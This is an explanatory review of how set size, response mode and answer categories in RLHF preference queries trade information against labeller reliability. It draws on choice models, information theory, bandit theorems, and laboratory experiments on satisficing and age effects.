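# How the number of response options in a human preference query affects answer quality and cognitive load

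## What a preference query is, and what counts as a response option

A preference query shows a person some options and asks them to choose the one they prefer or to rank them. AI developers collect large numbers of answers to these queries and train their systems on them. The options may be two short videos of a robot, four images, or nine drafts of a summary, and the query's designer decides how many to show.

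Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exists because some goals are very hard to write down. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and somebody has to supply the rule that assigns the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a poor handwritten rule can lead to unwanted behaviour. For example, the program may quit a game early to avoid a penalty. A formula for a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen would be even harder to write. But people can usually recognise good behaviour, and *Preference Data* (Lambert) points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In RLHF, therefore, people judge samples of behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

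Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the approach practical for complex tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Language models need much more feedback. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, so developers have a strong reason to learn as much as possible from each query.

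### From the screen to the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained this way. Suppose a user has typed "Explain to a child why the sea is salty". The model writes four answers, A, B, C and D. A labeller, one of about 40 contractors on the project, reads the request and the answers and ranks them from best to worst as B, D, A, C.

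Software splits this ranking into pairs: B over D, B over A, D over C and so on. Four answers make six pairs, and K answers make K(K−1)/2. The pairs go to a reward model, a second language model that reads a request x and an answer y and outputs a single number r(x, y). For one query, the training procedure tries to make this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

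Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred in a pair, y_l is the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between their scores into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model assigns high probability to the labeller's choices.

The six pairs provide less information than six separate judgements, since they all come from one person reading the same four texts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all queries into one pool, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, that is, fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by putting all pairs from one query in the same training step. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adds that averaging over the pairs stops queries with many answers from dominating the training. Without averaging, a query with nine answers (36 pairs) would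 count six times as much as a query with four.

The reward model then scores the language model's new answers in place of the labeller, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

As Lambert notes, the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown with it. If all four explanations of why the sea is salty were wrong, the labeller would still rank one of them first.

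### Set size, response mode and answer categories

Someone who wants to change the "number of options" in this query could change any of three things:

- *Set size* (K) is the number of items that the person compares in one query. In the example K = 4. A query with K = 2 is a pairwise comparison.
- *Response mode* is what the person must do with the set: pick the best item, pick the best and the worst, or rank them all.
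- *Answer categories* are the replies on offer for a fixed set of items. If the labeller sees only A and B, the screen may accept just "A" or "B", may add "tie", or may ask how much better the preferred answer is.

Answer categories vary widely. Christiano and colleagues let people choose either of two clips, call them equally good, or say they could not compare them. They recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs people could not compare. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle, on which the labeller must favour one response. Developers often reduce such replies to "A" or "B" before training. The finer categories then change the labeller's task, but the reward model learns nothing from the degrees of preference.

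Counting the possible replies shows how far apart set size and "options" can drift:

| What the labeller does | Set size | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of A and B | 2 | 2 |
| Picks the better of A and B, or "tie" | 2 | 3 |
| Rates A against B on an eight-point scale | 2 | 8 |
| Picks the best of A, B, C and D | 4 | 4 |
| Picks the best and the worst of the four | 4 | 12 |
| Ranks all four | 4 | 24 |

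The eight-point rating has twice as many possible replies as the pick from four, but the labeller reads only two answers instead of four. A ranking of nine answers, the largest set that InstructGPT's labellers saw, has 362,880 possible replies.

The research literature does not clearly distinguish the different meanings of "response option". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all human feedback as a choice from a set of options, and in a comparison the options are the two robot behaviours shown. Kaufmann and colleagues build on the same framework but count every possible ranking as an option, so a query that ranks four items has 24 options. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) distinguishes more carefully between pairwise comparisons, best-of-many choices, full rankings and sliders for strength of preference. A finding that "more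 options" make answers worse could therefore refer to more text to read, a harder task or a finer scale, which may have different effects.

### The logit choice model

People do not always pick the option they value most. Most work on reward learning describes their errors with the logit choice model. If option i has value r_i to the person, the probability that they pick it from a set S is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(\beta\, r_j)}$$

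For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with β = 1 it is the σ formula in the loss above. For rankings, it is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the person picks the best item according to the formula, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and repeats this until every item is ranked.

The consistency parameter β measures how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity they come closer to always picking the best option. Survey researchers call β the scale parameter, and papers on AI often call it the "rationality coefficient". The second name is slightly unfair, since β may fall simply because a labeller is tired.

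Suppose the labeller's values for the four answers are 3 for B, 2 for D, 1 for A and 0 for C, and β = 1. If the screen shows only B and D, the labeller picks B 73% of the time. If it shows all four, B's share drops to 64%. At β = 2 the figures are 88% and 86%. So people pick the best option less often from a larger set even when they are just as careful, because there are more answers they could pick by mistake. To show that large sets make people less reliable, an experimenter needs to show that accuracy falls by more than this, which means that β itself falls.

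The model also makes the strong assumption that the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on which other options are shown. With β = 1, the labeller picks B about 2.7 times as often as D, whether or not A and C are on the screen. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, which Kaufmann and colleagues warn real people may not obey.

Choices alone are not enough to estimate β, because doubling every value and halving β gives the same probabilities. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by assigning people a known goal and fitting β to their answers. They report that earlier work mostly set β to 1 or another constant, and they found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. A system that assumes a high β treats every answer as strong evidence,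 so a single mistake can lead it to almost rule out the labeller's true preferences.

Other researchers have adjusted the model directly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β for each answer according to how reliable it is likely to be. Ghosal and colleagues argue for a separate β for each type of feedback, since some types are harder to give than others. The same argument seems to apply to set size. If ranking nine answers is harder than comparing two, a system that uses one β for both will give the rankings too much weight.

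### Measuring answer quality

When a query has a best answer, researchers can measure accuracy as the share of people who find it. They can create a best answer by assigning people a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did. But ordinary preference queries have no correct answer, and people may behave differently when pursuing an assigned goal than when expressing their own taste.

The agreement rate, which is how often two people give the same answer to the same query, can be measured without an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Such figures mean little unless they are compared with the rate expected by chance, which is 1/K for a single pick from K options. Kaufmann and colleagues cite 60% agreement among researchers in early four-way labelling at OpenAI. Chance would produce 25% agreement on that task, but 50% on pairs.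 The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish error from taste. Two labellers may disagree about explanations of why the sea is salty because one was careless, or because one likes short explanations and the other likes detailed ones.

Repeat consistency avoids that problem by giving the same person the same query twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% where they had at first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. This sample is small, but larger datasets also contain a lot of inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at people who had rated answers to similar prompts in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of language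 models. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of those pairs of prompts, though some of the gap may reflect real differences between the prompts.

But consistency does not guarantee quality. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that labellers favour assertive answers over factual ones because facts are hard to check. A labeller who always chose the more assertive answer would get a perfect consistency score.

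Developers ultimately care about how well the trained system performs. InstructGPT was a clear success by this measure, since labellers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. But this result provides very little evidence about whether ranking four to nine answers was the right choice. It also depended on the requests, the amount of data and the training algorithm, and Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model on pairwise queries for comparison.

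### Measuring cognitive load

Response time is the easiest measure of load to collect, since the software can log it without extra questions. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query about two clips. But a fast answer can come from an easy query or from a labeller who has stopped paying attention.

Researchers can also ask people directly. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire, has people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. People usually fill it in after a block of queries, so their ratings describe the whole block and don't show which queries were hard. Bıyık used a simpler survey that asked people teaching a robot how easy its queries were to answer.

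Dropout, the share of people who quit before the end, is a behavioural measure of cognitive load. Kaufmann and colleagues note that labellers may opt out of a choice when the number of options overwhelms them. Dropout also distorts the other measures. If the least patient people leave a study of long rankings, the remaining answers will make long rankings look more reliable than they are.

### Reliability against information

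Kaufmann and colleagues note that a ranking can provide more information than a comparison of two items but places a higher cognitive burden on the labeller. Designers differ on how many options to show. Ouyang and colleagues showed four to nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster, while Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, expected nearly optimal answers as long as the number of options, K, is small.

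These positions are compatible. Comparing two answers settles one pair, while ranking nine settles 36. If β stays the same, ranking is more efficient unless it takes far longer. If β drops sharply because labellers can't keep nine explanations of the salty sea in mind, many of the 36 preferences will be close to random, and the reward model will learn from them as if they were real preferences. The choice of K therefore depends on how quickly labellers' judgments become less reliable as the set grows, and on whether the extra information in each judgment makes up for the lost reliability and the extra time.

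## Mathematical results on how much a larger set of options can teach

The logit choice model predicts that accuracy can fall steeply as the set grows, even at a constant β. Suppose β = 1 and one draft is worth one unit more than each of the others. A labeller then picks the best of K drafts with probability e/(e + K − 1), which is 73% for two drafts, 48% for four and 25% for nine. To be as accurate with nine drafts as with two, the labeller would need a β of about 3.1.

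Comparing these figures with chance is also misleading. The 73% is about 1.5 times the chance rate and the 25% is 2.3 times, so the same labeller seems to improve as the set grows. An experimenter has to calculate β from the share of correct picks, p, instead. In this example β = ln[p(K − 1)/(1 − p)]. If people found the best of four drafts 48% of the time, β would still be 1. If they found it 40% of the time, β would be 0.69, which is a real decline. Survey researchers have measured how β changes with set size, but almost all the mathematical results are for a constant β.

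### Bits per minute

Information theory gives a first estimate of the best set size. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a labeller never makes mistakes, and each of K drafts is equally likely to be the best, one pick gives log₂ K bits, which is one bit for two drafts, two for four, and three for eight. Each extra bit requires doubling the number of drafts, and the labeller has to read them all.

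The table shows what this means per minute of work. It uses illustrative times of 20 seconds for each draft and, in the last column, another 60 seconds to read the prompt.

| Set size | Bits per errorless pick | Bits per minute, drafts only | Bits per minute, with a 60-second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
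| 6 | 2.58 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 3.17 | 1.06 | 0.79 |

When the time to answer is proportional to the number of options, K, three options give the most information per minute, because the ratio log₂ K / K peaks at K = e, about 2.72, and three is the best whole number. The psychologist Amos Tversky made this argument for multiple-choice tests in *On the Optimal Number of Alternatives at a Choice Point* (1964). He showed that a test with a fixed total number of alternatives is most informative when each question has three.

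Counting the time to read the prompt moves the optimum to five options, because the labeller reads the prompt once however many options follow. In general, the best number of options, K, satisfies K(ln K − 1) = c, where c is the time to read the prompt divided by the time to read one option. With c = 3, as in the table, K is almost exactly five. If the prompt took ten times as long to read as each option, the best K would be nine. The information rates for four, five and six options are within 2% of each other, while the rate for a pair is 31% below the maximum. A designer who assumed that labellers make no errors would therefore have good reason to avoid pairs, but little reason to worry about choosing between four and five.

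*Increasing returns and the efficient organization of information* (Mandler, 2020) extended the argument to sequences of questions, such as a medical website that narrows down a diagnosis. To distinguish seven possible diagnoses with one question, a patient has to read seven answers. Two questions with three answers each can distinguish nine diagnoses, and the patient reads only six answers. Each added question multiplies the number of diagnoses that can be distinguished but only adds to the reading time. Mandler proved that in the tree of questions with the shortest worst-case reading time, no question on the longest path should have more than five answers. When there are many possible diagnoses, nearly all the questions on that path should have three.

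The result depends on whether people have to read the last answer. Someone who sees "Are you allergic to penicillin?" knows what "no" means without reading it, so the time grows with K − 1 instead of K. Mandler showed that questions with two answers are best in this case. In the calculation above, two options would give 1 bit per unit of time, three would give 0.79 and four would give 0.67.

A labeller has to read every draft to judge it, so reading time for a preference query should grow with the number of drafts, K. Comparison time may grow with K − 1, because a labeller can keep the best draft so far in mind and check each new one against it, which takes three comparisons for four drafts. Reading probably takes most of the time for long texts, but comparing may take longer for images that people take in at a glance, in which case the calculation favours pairs.

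*Fixed or mixed*, a comparison of exam formats in a training programme on fetal monitoring, describes three options per question as the consensus recommendation. It also notes that advocates of three options often assume response time is proportional to the number of options. In that comparison, a test with three options per question was about as reliable as one with four (0.78 against 0.79).

Budescu and Nevo (1985), in *Optimal Number of Options*, tested the assumption that the time needed to answer a question is proportional to its number of options. They gave people three tests in versions with two, three, four and five options, and recorded how many questions people attempted in the first 10 and 15 minutes. People consistently worked more slowly when there were more options, but the time they took was not strictly proportional to the number of options. A looser version of the assumption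 fitted the mathematical reasoning test, but only partly fitted the vocabulary and reading comprehension tests.

*A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* reports an experiment with 150 questions about conversations, in which the median response took only two seconds longer with five options than with four. The five-option questions were slightly harder and separated strong from weak test takers better. But exam options are usually short, and some are deliberately wrong. Comparing nine drafts of a summary is much more work, so a designer needs timings from the actual labelling task before using any of these optima.

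### What mistakes do to the calculation

Real labellers make mistakes, and an answer that may be wrong carries less information. If a labeller picks the best of K drafts with probability p, and the errors fall evenly on the other drafts, the information in one pick is

$$I = \log_2 K + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

Suppose a labeller is right 80% of the time with two drafts and 60% of the time with four. The pair gives 0.28 bits and the set of four gives 0.40. With the 60-second prompt, the two are nearly equal per minute, at 0.167 and 0.169 bits. Without the prompt, the pair is better, at 0.42 bits per minute against 0.30.

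Accuracy can drop from 80% on pairs to 60% on sets of four without the labeller losing focus. If the best draft's rivals are again as good as one another, a labeller with a constant β who gets 80% of pairs right should find the best of four only 57% of the time, so 60% is slightly better than expected. At 57%, the set of four gives 0.34 bits. With nine drafts, accuracy falls to 33% and the information to 0.25 bits, which is less than the pair gives. Ordinary errors, without any fatigue, are therefore enough to remove the advantage of large sets when the labeller only picks a winner. In this example, the best set size counting the prompt falls from five to two or three.

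Rankings provide much more information than single picks. An errorless ranking of four drafts gives log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, compared with 2 bits for an errorless pick. For nine drafts, a ranking gives 18.5 bits and a pick gives 3.2. It is harder to tell from bit counts whether this advantage remains when people make mistakes, because the errors in a ranking depend on each other.

### Picking one winner

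Bits are also a rough measure of usefulness, since a developer usually wants something more specific, such as the best draft in a pool. If the labeller made no errors, large sets would be very efficient for that goal, because each pick from K drafts eliminates K − 1 of them. Finding the best of nine takes eight pairwise comparisons, four picks from sets of three, or one pick from all nine, and the labeller reads 16, 12 or 9 drafts in total, counting repeats. The pairwise comparisons provide more bits, but some of those bits are about the order of the losing drafts.

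Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found that this advantage disappears when labellers make mistakes and the items are close in value. In their problem, a learner repeatedly shows k of n items to a labeller whose choices follow the Plackett–Luce model. The learner can use earlier answers to choose each set. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must name a nearly best item, meaning one that the labeller would choose over the true best with probability greater than ½ − ε.

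If the labeller only picks a winner, Saha and Gopalan proved that the number of queries must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

In the worst case, the set size k does not affect the order of magnitude of the number of queries a learner needs, whether it shows pairs or 50 items at a time.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, item 1 is slightly better than all the others, which are equally good. In the second, some other item, a, is slightly better than item 1, and nothing else has changed. A reliable learner must be able to tell these worlds apart for every possible a. Only queries that include a help, because the other queries produce the same pattern of answers in both worlds.

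Even when item a is in the set, the labeller picks it only about once in k queries, so a single answer provides little evidence about it. Saha and Gopalan show that the evidence about item a from one query is at most (1/k)(R − 1/R)², where R = (½ + ε)/(½ − ε) is the ratio between a slightly better item and an ordinary one. A set contains at most k such rivals, so the evidence about all of them together is at most k × (1/k)(R − 1/R)² = (R − 1/R)², which does not depend on k. A larger set tests more items at once, but the labeller picks each one proportionally less often.

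The same cancellation appears in their algorithm Trace-the-Best, which keeps a champion and repeatedly shows it with k − 1 challengers. If the most frequent winner beats the champion convincingly, it becomes the new champion. A larger k means fewer batches to get through the pool, but each batch needs more repetitions to give a reliable result. For 100 drafts, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm schedules about 219,000 picks from sets of four or 194,000 from sets of nine.

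Using that many queries to choose one draft is impractical. The numbers are so large because the algorithm has to work even when all 100 drafts are almost equally good, though choosing the wrong one does the least harm in that case. If one draft is obviously better than the rest, the problem is closer to the errorless tournament, and large sets can save queries. The theorem is most relevant to a developer whose model writes many similar answers.

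It also relies on assumptions that people may not meet. The labeller's answers have to be independent of each other, but Trace-the-Best would show the same four drafts about 6,600 times, and one person would remember their previous answer. A developer could ask a different person each time, but the model would then describe how a crowd divides between the drafts instead of how much one person likes them.

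The algorithm also depends on the odds of people choosing one item over another staying the same whatever else is in the set. This lets it treat a choice of B from A, B, C and D as three pairwise wins for B without bias. If adding C changes how people compare B with D, the pairwise estimates could be wrong no matter how many answers the learner collects.

### Ranking several items

Saha and Gopalan found a very different result when the labeller ranks the top m items of the set in order. The minimum number of queries falls to the order of

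$$\frac{n}{m\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

so a ranking of the top three can do the work of about three single picks. Trace-the-Best achieves this saving too, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the example with 100 drafts, full rankings reduce its schedule from 219,000 queries to about 55,000 for sets of four, and from 194,000 to about 22,000 for sets of nine.

The reason is that a Plackett–Luce ranking is a series of picks: for four drafts, one pick from four, one from three and one from two. For drafts of nearly equal value, the evidence in a pick from j items is proportional to

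$$\beta^2\,\frac{j-1}{j}$$

This is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely unknown values can be estimated from data, added up over the items in the set. With β = 1, a pick from two scores 0.5, a pick from four 0.75 and a pick from nine 0.89. The score never reaches 1, so a single pick always gives less information than two pairwise comparisons, however large the set.

The scores in a ranking add up, so ranking four drafts scores 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.92, equivalent to 3.8 separate comparisons. Ranking nine is equivalent to 12.3. These figures quantify a problem with the training data for InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. The six pairs from a ranking of four contain about as much evidence as four independent judgements, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine about as much as twelve.

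*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found a similar result in simulation. Its learner asked 25 queries about simulated driving and about landing a spacecraft, with three or five options in each. Learning from full rankings was significantly faster than learning from the best option alone at both set sizes, and ranking three options taught as much as picking the best of five. The Fisher calculation predicts that ranking three should teach more than picking from five, with scores of 1.17 and 0.8, but it assumes randomly composed sets of nearly equal items, and a learning system rarely sees only those.

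### Learning a reward model from rankings

Saha and Gopalan's learner treats every item separately, so feedback on one draft gives it no information about another. A reward model, however, has to generalise to new prompts and answers. Theorists usually study generalisation with a simplified model in which an answer's value is a weighted sum of d known features and the learner estimates the weights.

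For several years, the proven error bounds for such learners grew with the set size K. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (Zhu et al., 2023) studied learning from a fixed dataset of rankings, and its bound grows as K². *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee et al.) let the learner choose which questions to send to labellers, and its bound grows as K³. Thekumparampil et al. (2024) also proved a bound that grows as K³, for ranking a single pool of items. The K³ factor makes the bound about 91 times larger for rankings of nine items than for pairs.

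In the Plackett–Luce model, the order of any two items within a ranking follows the same probabilities as a separate comparison of those items. A learner could therefore keep only one pair from each ranking and do as well as if each query had asked about a pair. The upper limits on error grew with K, the number of items ranked, because the proofs made those limits too loose.

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a guarantee that improves with set size. In each of T rounds, their learner receives a random prompt and selects up to K answers from a pool, and a labeller ranks them. At the end the learner chooses what it believes to be the best answer for each prompt. The guarantee concerns the average gap in value between the truly best answer and the chosen one. If every set has K answers, it is

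$$\text{gap} = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}\right)$$

The Õ notation omits constants and slowly growing factors. By this formula, moving from pairs to sets of eight halves the guaranteed gap for the same number of queries, or achieves the same guaranteed gap with a quarter of the queries. If the sets differ in size, the harmonic mean of their sizes, which gives small sets more weight, replaces K.

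The learner starts out knowing nothing about the d weights. The proof relies on this uncertainty being limited and on each ranking reducing it. The final gap depends on how uncertain the learner still is about the difference between the best answer and the one it chose.

The algorithm, M-AUPO, starts each set with the pair whose ranking would be most informative. It then adds answers, up to K in total, as long as they do not lower the set's average uncertainty. This average is therefore at least as high as the uncertainty about the two answers that matter. The total uncertainty that all the sets can use up is limited, and a set of eight uses up four times as much of it as a pair with the same average uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty must therefore shrink faster when the sets are larger.

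Lee and colleagues also proved that no method can push the worst-case gap below the order of d/(K√T). The gap they guarantee for their own method is √K times this limit. The number of queries needed for a given gap therefore falls at least as fast as 1/K, but these results do not establish whether a better method could make it fall as fast as 1/K².

The formula above is the main term of the guarantee. A second term shrinks faster as T grows but starts out very large. For the version of M-AUPO that splits rankings into pairs, this term is d²e^(6B)/T, where B is an upper limit on the size of the weights. With five features, sets of ten, B = 1 and all omitted constants set to one, it stays larger than the first term until about 40 million queries. For the version that learns from whole rankings, the second term is another K⁴ times larger. The theorem alone therefore provides very little information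 about a project with 50,000 queries.

Lee and colleagues simulated sets of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 answers in an artificial problem with five features, and larger sets gave smaller gaps within 200 rounds. The choice of answers also mattered. When the learner used whole rankings of five answers, choosing those answers with M-AUPO left a final gap of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for choosing them at random.

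They found the same benefit from larger sets on two collections of real questions and answers, with each answer described by 2,048 features taken from a language model. The version that splits rankings into pairs did better in the artificial problem and needs less computation. This gives some support to the way Ouyang and colleagues prepared their data.

No person ranked anything in these experiments. In the tests with real questions, an existing reward model supplied the "true" values, and the software drew rankings from them. This simulated labeller is exactly as consistent when ranking seven answers as when ranking two. The experiments confirm that the algorithm can use the extra information in a ranking when that information exists.

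### Counting reading time

Saha and Gopalan's theorem shows that the number of full rankings needed falls in proportion to the set size K, and Lee and colleagues' guarantee has the same form. Each ranking covers K drafts, so people read roughly the same total number of drafts with small and large sets. If the time for each query grows in proportion to K, the total time also stays the same, at least in order of magnitude.

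A long prompt can still favour ranking larger sets, because a labeller reads the prompt only once per query. Constant factors also favour rankings when sets are small, because a ranking of four takes twice as much reading as a pair but is worth 3.8 comparisons. Larger sets help much less when the labeller picks only one draft. The number of queries hardly falls, so unless the prompt is long, reading each additional draft is mostly wasted effort.

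### If consistency falls as the set grows

All these theorems assume that β stays fixed as K grows. β can be treated as part of the items' values and left out of the notation, but the number of queries depends on it strongly. When two drafts are close in value, the labeller's chance of choosing the better one exceeds one half by about β/4 times the difference in value. This margin is the ε in the theorems, and the number of queries needed is proportional to 1/ε², so halving β quadruples it.

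For full rankings of large sets, evidence grows roughly in proportion to Kβ². If β fell in proportion to 1/√K, a ranking of 40 drafts would provide no more evidence than a ranking of ten. If β fell more steeply, the larger set would provide less evidence, even before accounting for the extra time.

The Fisher calculation gives break-even points for the smaller sets that developers use. The table shows how much of their pairwise β labellers must keep for the larger query to be as good as pairwise comparisons. The figures are illustrative and assume drafts of nearly equal value, the same reading times as before, and labellers who need no extra time to rank the drafts.

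| Query | Worth in pairwise comparisons, at equal β | Break-even β per query | Break-even β per minute, with a 60-second prompt | Break-even β per minute, drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 4 | 1.5 | 82% | 97% | Pairs are better even at equal β |
| Pick the best of 9 | 1.8 | 75% | Pairs are better even at equal β | Pairs are better even at equal β |
| Rank 4 | 3.8 | 51% | 60% | 72% |
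| Rank 9 | 12.3 | 28% | 44% | 60% |

With the prompt included, a 3% fall in β is enough to cancel the advantage of picking the best of four drafts. Rankings can tolerate much larger falls. At β = 1, a labeller gets 73% of pairs right when the drafts differ by one unit. Ranking four drafts breaks even when β falls to 0.6, where the same labeller would get 65% of such pairs right. Ranking nine breaks even at β = 0.44, where the labeller would get 61% right.

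Assuming that sorting takes no time favors rankings. Even the most efficient method can need five comparisons to order four drafts and 19 to order nine. If each comparison takes ten seconds on top of the reading, the break-even points with the prompt rise from 60% to 67% for four drafts and from 44% to 56% for nine. People who can't remember nine drafts will also have to reread some of them, which would raise the break-even point for nine above 56%.

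β may also vary within a single ranking. The Plackett–Luce model uses one β from the first pick to the last, but a labeller might choose the best of nine drafts with care and then put the middle five in almost any order. In that case a developer could ask for the top two only. At a constant β, the top two of nine are worth 3.5 pairwise comparisons, nearly as much as a full ranking of four. The labeller would still have to read all nine drafts, however, and with the 60-second prompt the break-even β would be 82%.

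## Laboratory tasks with a known best answer

The break-even points above depend on how far β falls as the set grows, which can't be derived mathematically. Psychologists and economists have come closest to measuring it with tasks that have one objectively best option, so they can count mistakes.

### Response time

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to watch a group of lamps and press the matching key as soon as one lit up. Their reaction time T grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, K:

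$$T = a + b \log_2(K+1)$$

Here a is a fixed delay and b is the time that each extra bit of uncertainty adds, typically around 0.15 seconds. Ray Hyman found the same pattern a year later, and psychologists call it Hick's law. Going from seven lamps to 15 adds no more time than going from three to seven.

Hick's law may not carry over to preference queries, because Hick's participants had nothing to compare. Only one lamp lit up at a time, each lamp had one correct key, and people knew the keys well. With enough practice, adding lamps barely increases response time. If the law did carry over, the largest possible set would always be the most efficient, because response time and the information in an errorless pick would both grow with the logarithm of K, and a larger set would spread the fixed part of the time over more bits.

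If labellers read every draft, the time they take should grow roughly in proportion to the number of long drafts, because practice speeds up reading very little. Several experiments suggest that people often don't read every draft.

### Stopping at a good-enough option

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) asked 22 students to choose among amounts of money, each written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 sums, and students picked one with no time limit. They made 657 choices. At the end of the session, they received $10 plus the value of their picks in two randomly chosen rounds, an average of $32 in total.

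| Options | Missed the best, short sums | Average loss | Missed the best, long sums | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | $0.41 | 24% | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | $1.10 | 56% | $4.00 |
| 40 | 29% | $2.30 | 65% | $7.12 |

One explanation is that students looked at every option but judged the values less accurately in large sets. Caplin and colleagues tested this by fitting a model in which a student sees each value with a random error. This is the logit choice model, with β inversely proportional to the error's standard deviation. The fitted standard deviation rose from $1.90 with ten short sums to $3.57 with forty, and from $3.34 to $6.50 for long sums. In this model, β fell by nearly half in both cases.

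However, the model fitted badly. In a second experiment with 76 students, it predicted that they would miss the best of 40 long sums 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. If the students had misjudged values badly enough to miss it that often, they would also often have swapped a good option for a worse one, which they rarely did.

The second experiment recorded those swaps. Students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round, and were paid for whichever option they had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep their selection on the best option found so far. Most changes were to a higher-value option, as they would be if students worked out one sum at a time and kept the better option. The number of options had no effect on how often students switched to a worse one.

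So the students compared options well but stopped too early. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people search until they find something good enough, which he called satisficing. Caplin and colleagues estimated the good-enough level for each set size. With short sums it was about $9.50 for ten options, $11 for twenty and $15.50 for forty. A rule of stopping above the estimated level and continuing below it matched 82% to 90% of the students' decisions for short sums and 78% to 81% for long ones, compared with half for guessing. A rule of searching for a fixed time fit the data poorly, because students who found a high value first stopped quickly and those who kept switching took much longer.

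Search theory doesn't predict that stopping levels rise with set size. If each further sum takes the same effort and has the same chance of being valuable, the best stopping level doesn't depend on how many sums remain. With larger sets, students were pickier than is optimal under this theory, and still missed the best option more often.

About half of the students in the second experiment searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best sum was near the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure, and similarly found that people chose well among the items they looked at, but that where they looked biased their choices. A developer can shuffle the drafts so that position doesn't favour particular ones, but people may still skip the last draft they are shown.

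If labellers behave like these students, the usual way of processing their answers would record comparisons they never made. Suppose a labeller reads three of nine drafts, likes the third and picks it. The software records eight wins for that draft, six of them over drafts the labeller never read. Lowering β would discount all eight wins, although two should count fully and the other six shouldn't count at all. The problem would be worst when the drafts are good, because the labeller would stop sooner. If no draft was good enough for the labeller, they would read all nine, and the pick would be a real comparison.

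### Smaller sets and older participants

Caplin and colleagues' smallest set had ten options, larger than any set InstructGPT's labellers saw. Tibor Besedeš, Cary Deck and other economists ran a series of experiments that started from four. Participants chose between options, each a bet on a deck of 100 cards. The deck had several types of card, and a table showed how many there were of each type and which types each option covered. An option won if the computer drew a card that it covered, so the best option was the one that covered the most cards, and the ranking did not depend on a participant's attitude to risk.

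Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012), in *Age Effects and Heuristics In Decision Making*, gave eight of these tasks to 127 members of an online panel, aged from 18 to over 80. A winning bet paid $1. People found the best of four options 47% of the time and the best of 13 options 35% of the time. Across all tasks, people aged 40 or under chose the best option 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people over 60. Going from four options to 13 reduced accuracy more for the over-60s.

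Higher stakes did not improve accuracy. When 63 new participants were offered $10 for a winning bet, they spent 22% longer on each decision. The younger group was right 57% of the time, compared with 56% on the same tasks with low stakes, and the older group was right 21% of the time, compared with 32%. Many older participants seemed to be counting how many types of card an option covered and ignoring how many cards there were of each type, an error that higher pay did not correct.

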